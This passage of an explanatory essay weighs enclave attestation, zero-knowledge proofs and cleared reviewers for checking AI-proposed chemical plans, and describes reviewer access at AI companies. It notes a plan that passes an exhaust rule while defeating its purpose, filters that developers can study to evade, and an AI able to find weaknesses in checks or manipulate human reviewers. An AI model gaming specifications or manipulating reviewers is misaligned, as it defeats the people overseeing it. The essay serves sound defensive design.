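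*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this built for AI agents. It shows users that a reply went through a published safety filter without revealing the developer's agent. When the enclave starts, it records a hash of the filter's code. For each reply, it signs that hash together with a hash of the request and the reply. A user can compute both hashes and check the signature. In tests, the check caught all 210 attempts to change the filter, the signed statement or the reply.

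The signature does not cover the secret agent and would not automatically cover secret plans, so the chemical company's program would have to compute the Merkle root from the plans and random strings it received and include that root in the signed result. Otherwise the company could show the enclave 1,000 harmless recipes and commit to different ones.

#### Speed

Jin and colleagues found that the agent and filter ran 25% to 38% slower in the enclave. Signing a statement took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. If the safety verifier normally needed a minute per plan, the whole set would take up to 23 hours instead of 17. By comparison, a zero-knowledge proof for GPT-2 took about 1,560 times as long as running the model.

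Large neural networks were much slower in early enclaves, which could use only ordinary processors. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran safety tests on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights:

| Where the model ran | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, inside an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Processor with as many cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
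| Graphics card, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics card, mostly because it ran on a CPU. Newer graphics cards also have a protected mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that this mode reduced the throughput of Nvidia's H100 by 4% to 8%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200, but 30% to 40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, so independent measurements would be useful.

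#### Whom the auditor has to trust

The auditor has to trust whoever made the hardware. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), this means trusting the manufacturer's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from traces such as timing. In the test by Jin and colleagues, users had to trust Amazon, which ran the enclave. If the chemical company extracted a signing key from a machine in its own building, it could sign "all 1,000 plans passed" without checking any of them. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this dependence on hardware, which is the main reason Xia and colleagues give for using one even though it needs much more computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves on AI chips still need research and development before regulators can rely on them.

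Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each auditor can choose which signature to trust. But one broken enclave can leak everything inside it. That matters less if the company runs the enclaves itself and the only secrets in them are its own plans.

An enclave can also hide the regulator's information from the company. In the earlier design for a secret specification, the company had to read the regulator's list of toxic products. In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, the auditor and the model's owner each send encrypted files to the enclave, which releases only a single overall result. A regulator could submit its list the same way. It would need to limit the number of runs, because a company could gradually discover what was on the list by testing one recipe after another.

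*KNOX* (2026) describes a hardware-based system in which a fixed language model judges whether a proposed action complies with a given rule. The hardware signs the verdict, and the system blocks the action if the verdict is "non-compliant". The hardware also signs a record when a run stops early, so nobody can pass off a tampered run as an interrupted one. In the laboratory, this would prevent people from justifying a redraw by falsely claiming that a run was interrupted.

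Even so, Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. Their content filter caught only 54% of unsafe material, and developers can study the published filter to find ways around it.

### A plan that obeys the rule and defeats its purpose

Suppose the safety specification limits a toxic gas in the laboratory's exhaust to 5 parts per million. One of the 1,000 plans would normally produce 100 parts per million, but it runs the fans so hard that 20 times as much air goes through the vent. The reading falls to 5 and the plan passes, although just as much gas reaches the neighbours.

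If the company published its plans, any chemist could read the recipe, and one who did would probably ask why the fans were at full power. A zero-knowledge proof correctly certifies that the recipe passed but hides it from outside chemists. This is a serious objection to relying on proofs alone, because they remove outside scrutiny from exactly the plans that the specification fails to catch.

The number of readers can matter more than their skill. If 300 outside readers each had an independent 1% chance of noticing the fans, the chance that at least one would notice is 95%. For three independent experts with a 30% chance each, it is 66%.

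*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) more broadly questions whether machine-checkable proofs can protect against dangerous AI output. It argues that people don't know how to formally verify most of what they want from a powerful AI system, and that any checking mechanism will probably have weaknesses. An AI system that proposes thousands of recipes may find those weaknesses without anyone intending it to.

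Outsiders can still study the published rules. They could write their own recipe with powerful fans, show that it passes and get the specification changed, much as Trail of Bits exposed the errors in Google's program. The company could offer a reward for such recipes. But outsiders would have to think of the trick themselves, which is harder than noticing it in a recipe they can read.

### Combining proofs with cleared reviewers

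The company could restore some of this scrutiny by giving a few reviewers confidential access. It would still prove in zero knowledge that all 1,000 plans passed. After the draw, but before the laboratory started work, it would send the reviewers the chosen plan, a random sample of the others and the random strings that open their commitments. The reviewers would check each of these plans against the public root to confirm that the proof covered it.

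The reviewers wouldn't need to recalculate any temperatures, so they could spend their time on what the specification might have missed and then publish a signed verdict. If five of the 1,000 plans used the fan trick, the three experts above would reduce the chance that the laboratory carried out one of them from 0.5% to about 0.17%. Finding out whether the set contained any such plans would take far more reading, because reviewers would have to open 450 plans just to have a 95% chance of opening at least one of the five.

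A veto should cancel the whole batch, so that a friendly reviewer can't give the company an excuse to redraw.

#### Reviewers inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to give outside reviewers this kind of access, though to models and safety practices rather than sealed plans. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic's reasoning is similar to the chemical company's. Some safety information could help malicious actors or competitors, so Anthropic shares it with reviewers, who then publish their evidence and conclusions.

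According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can't block METR's reports. It can have only narrow categories of information removed, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The chemical company's reviewers would need a similar right, so they could say "we object to plan 417" without explaining how to make the product.

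OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

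#### What the reviewers could miss

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that the six researchers will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's output and that some material will go unreviewed. A set of 1,000 recipes is much smaller than that output, but one reviewer working at the pace assumed earlier for a toxicologist would still need about three months to read it.

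Reviewers may also depend on the company they review. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. Accenture, for example, is both an evaluator and a business partner of Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and that a group of evaluators has called for reviewers to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A regulator could pay the chemical company's reviewers from a fee that every company owes, whatever the verdict.

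Tom's Guide also notes that AI companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see. Commitments would limit this control, because the beacon determines the sample and the company can't swap a plan after publishing the root. However, commitments would not reveal an unrecorded vessel like the one described earlier.

Some dangerous plans could get past any human reader. A recipe might rely on a reaction that no chemist has documented, or spread its harmful effect over 40 steps that each look ordinary. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that a formal check is especially likely to have weaknesses if people read the output, since a capable AI system could write something that manipulates them. The strict format suggested earlier for plans that a language model judges would leave less room for persuasion here too, but it omits the reason for each step, which is often what a reviewer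 most needs.
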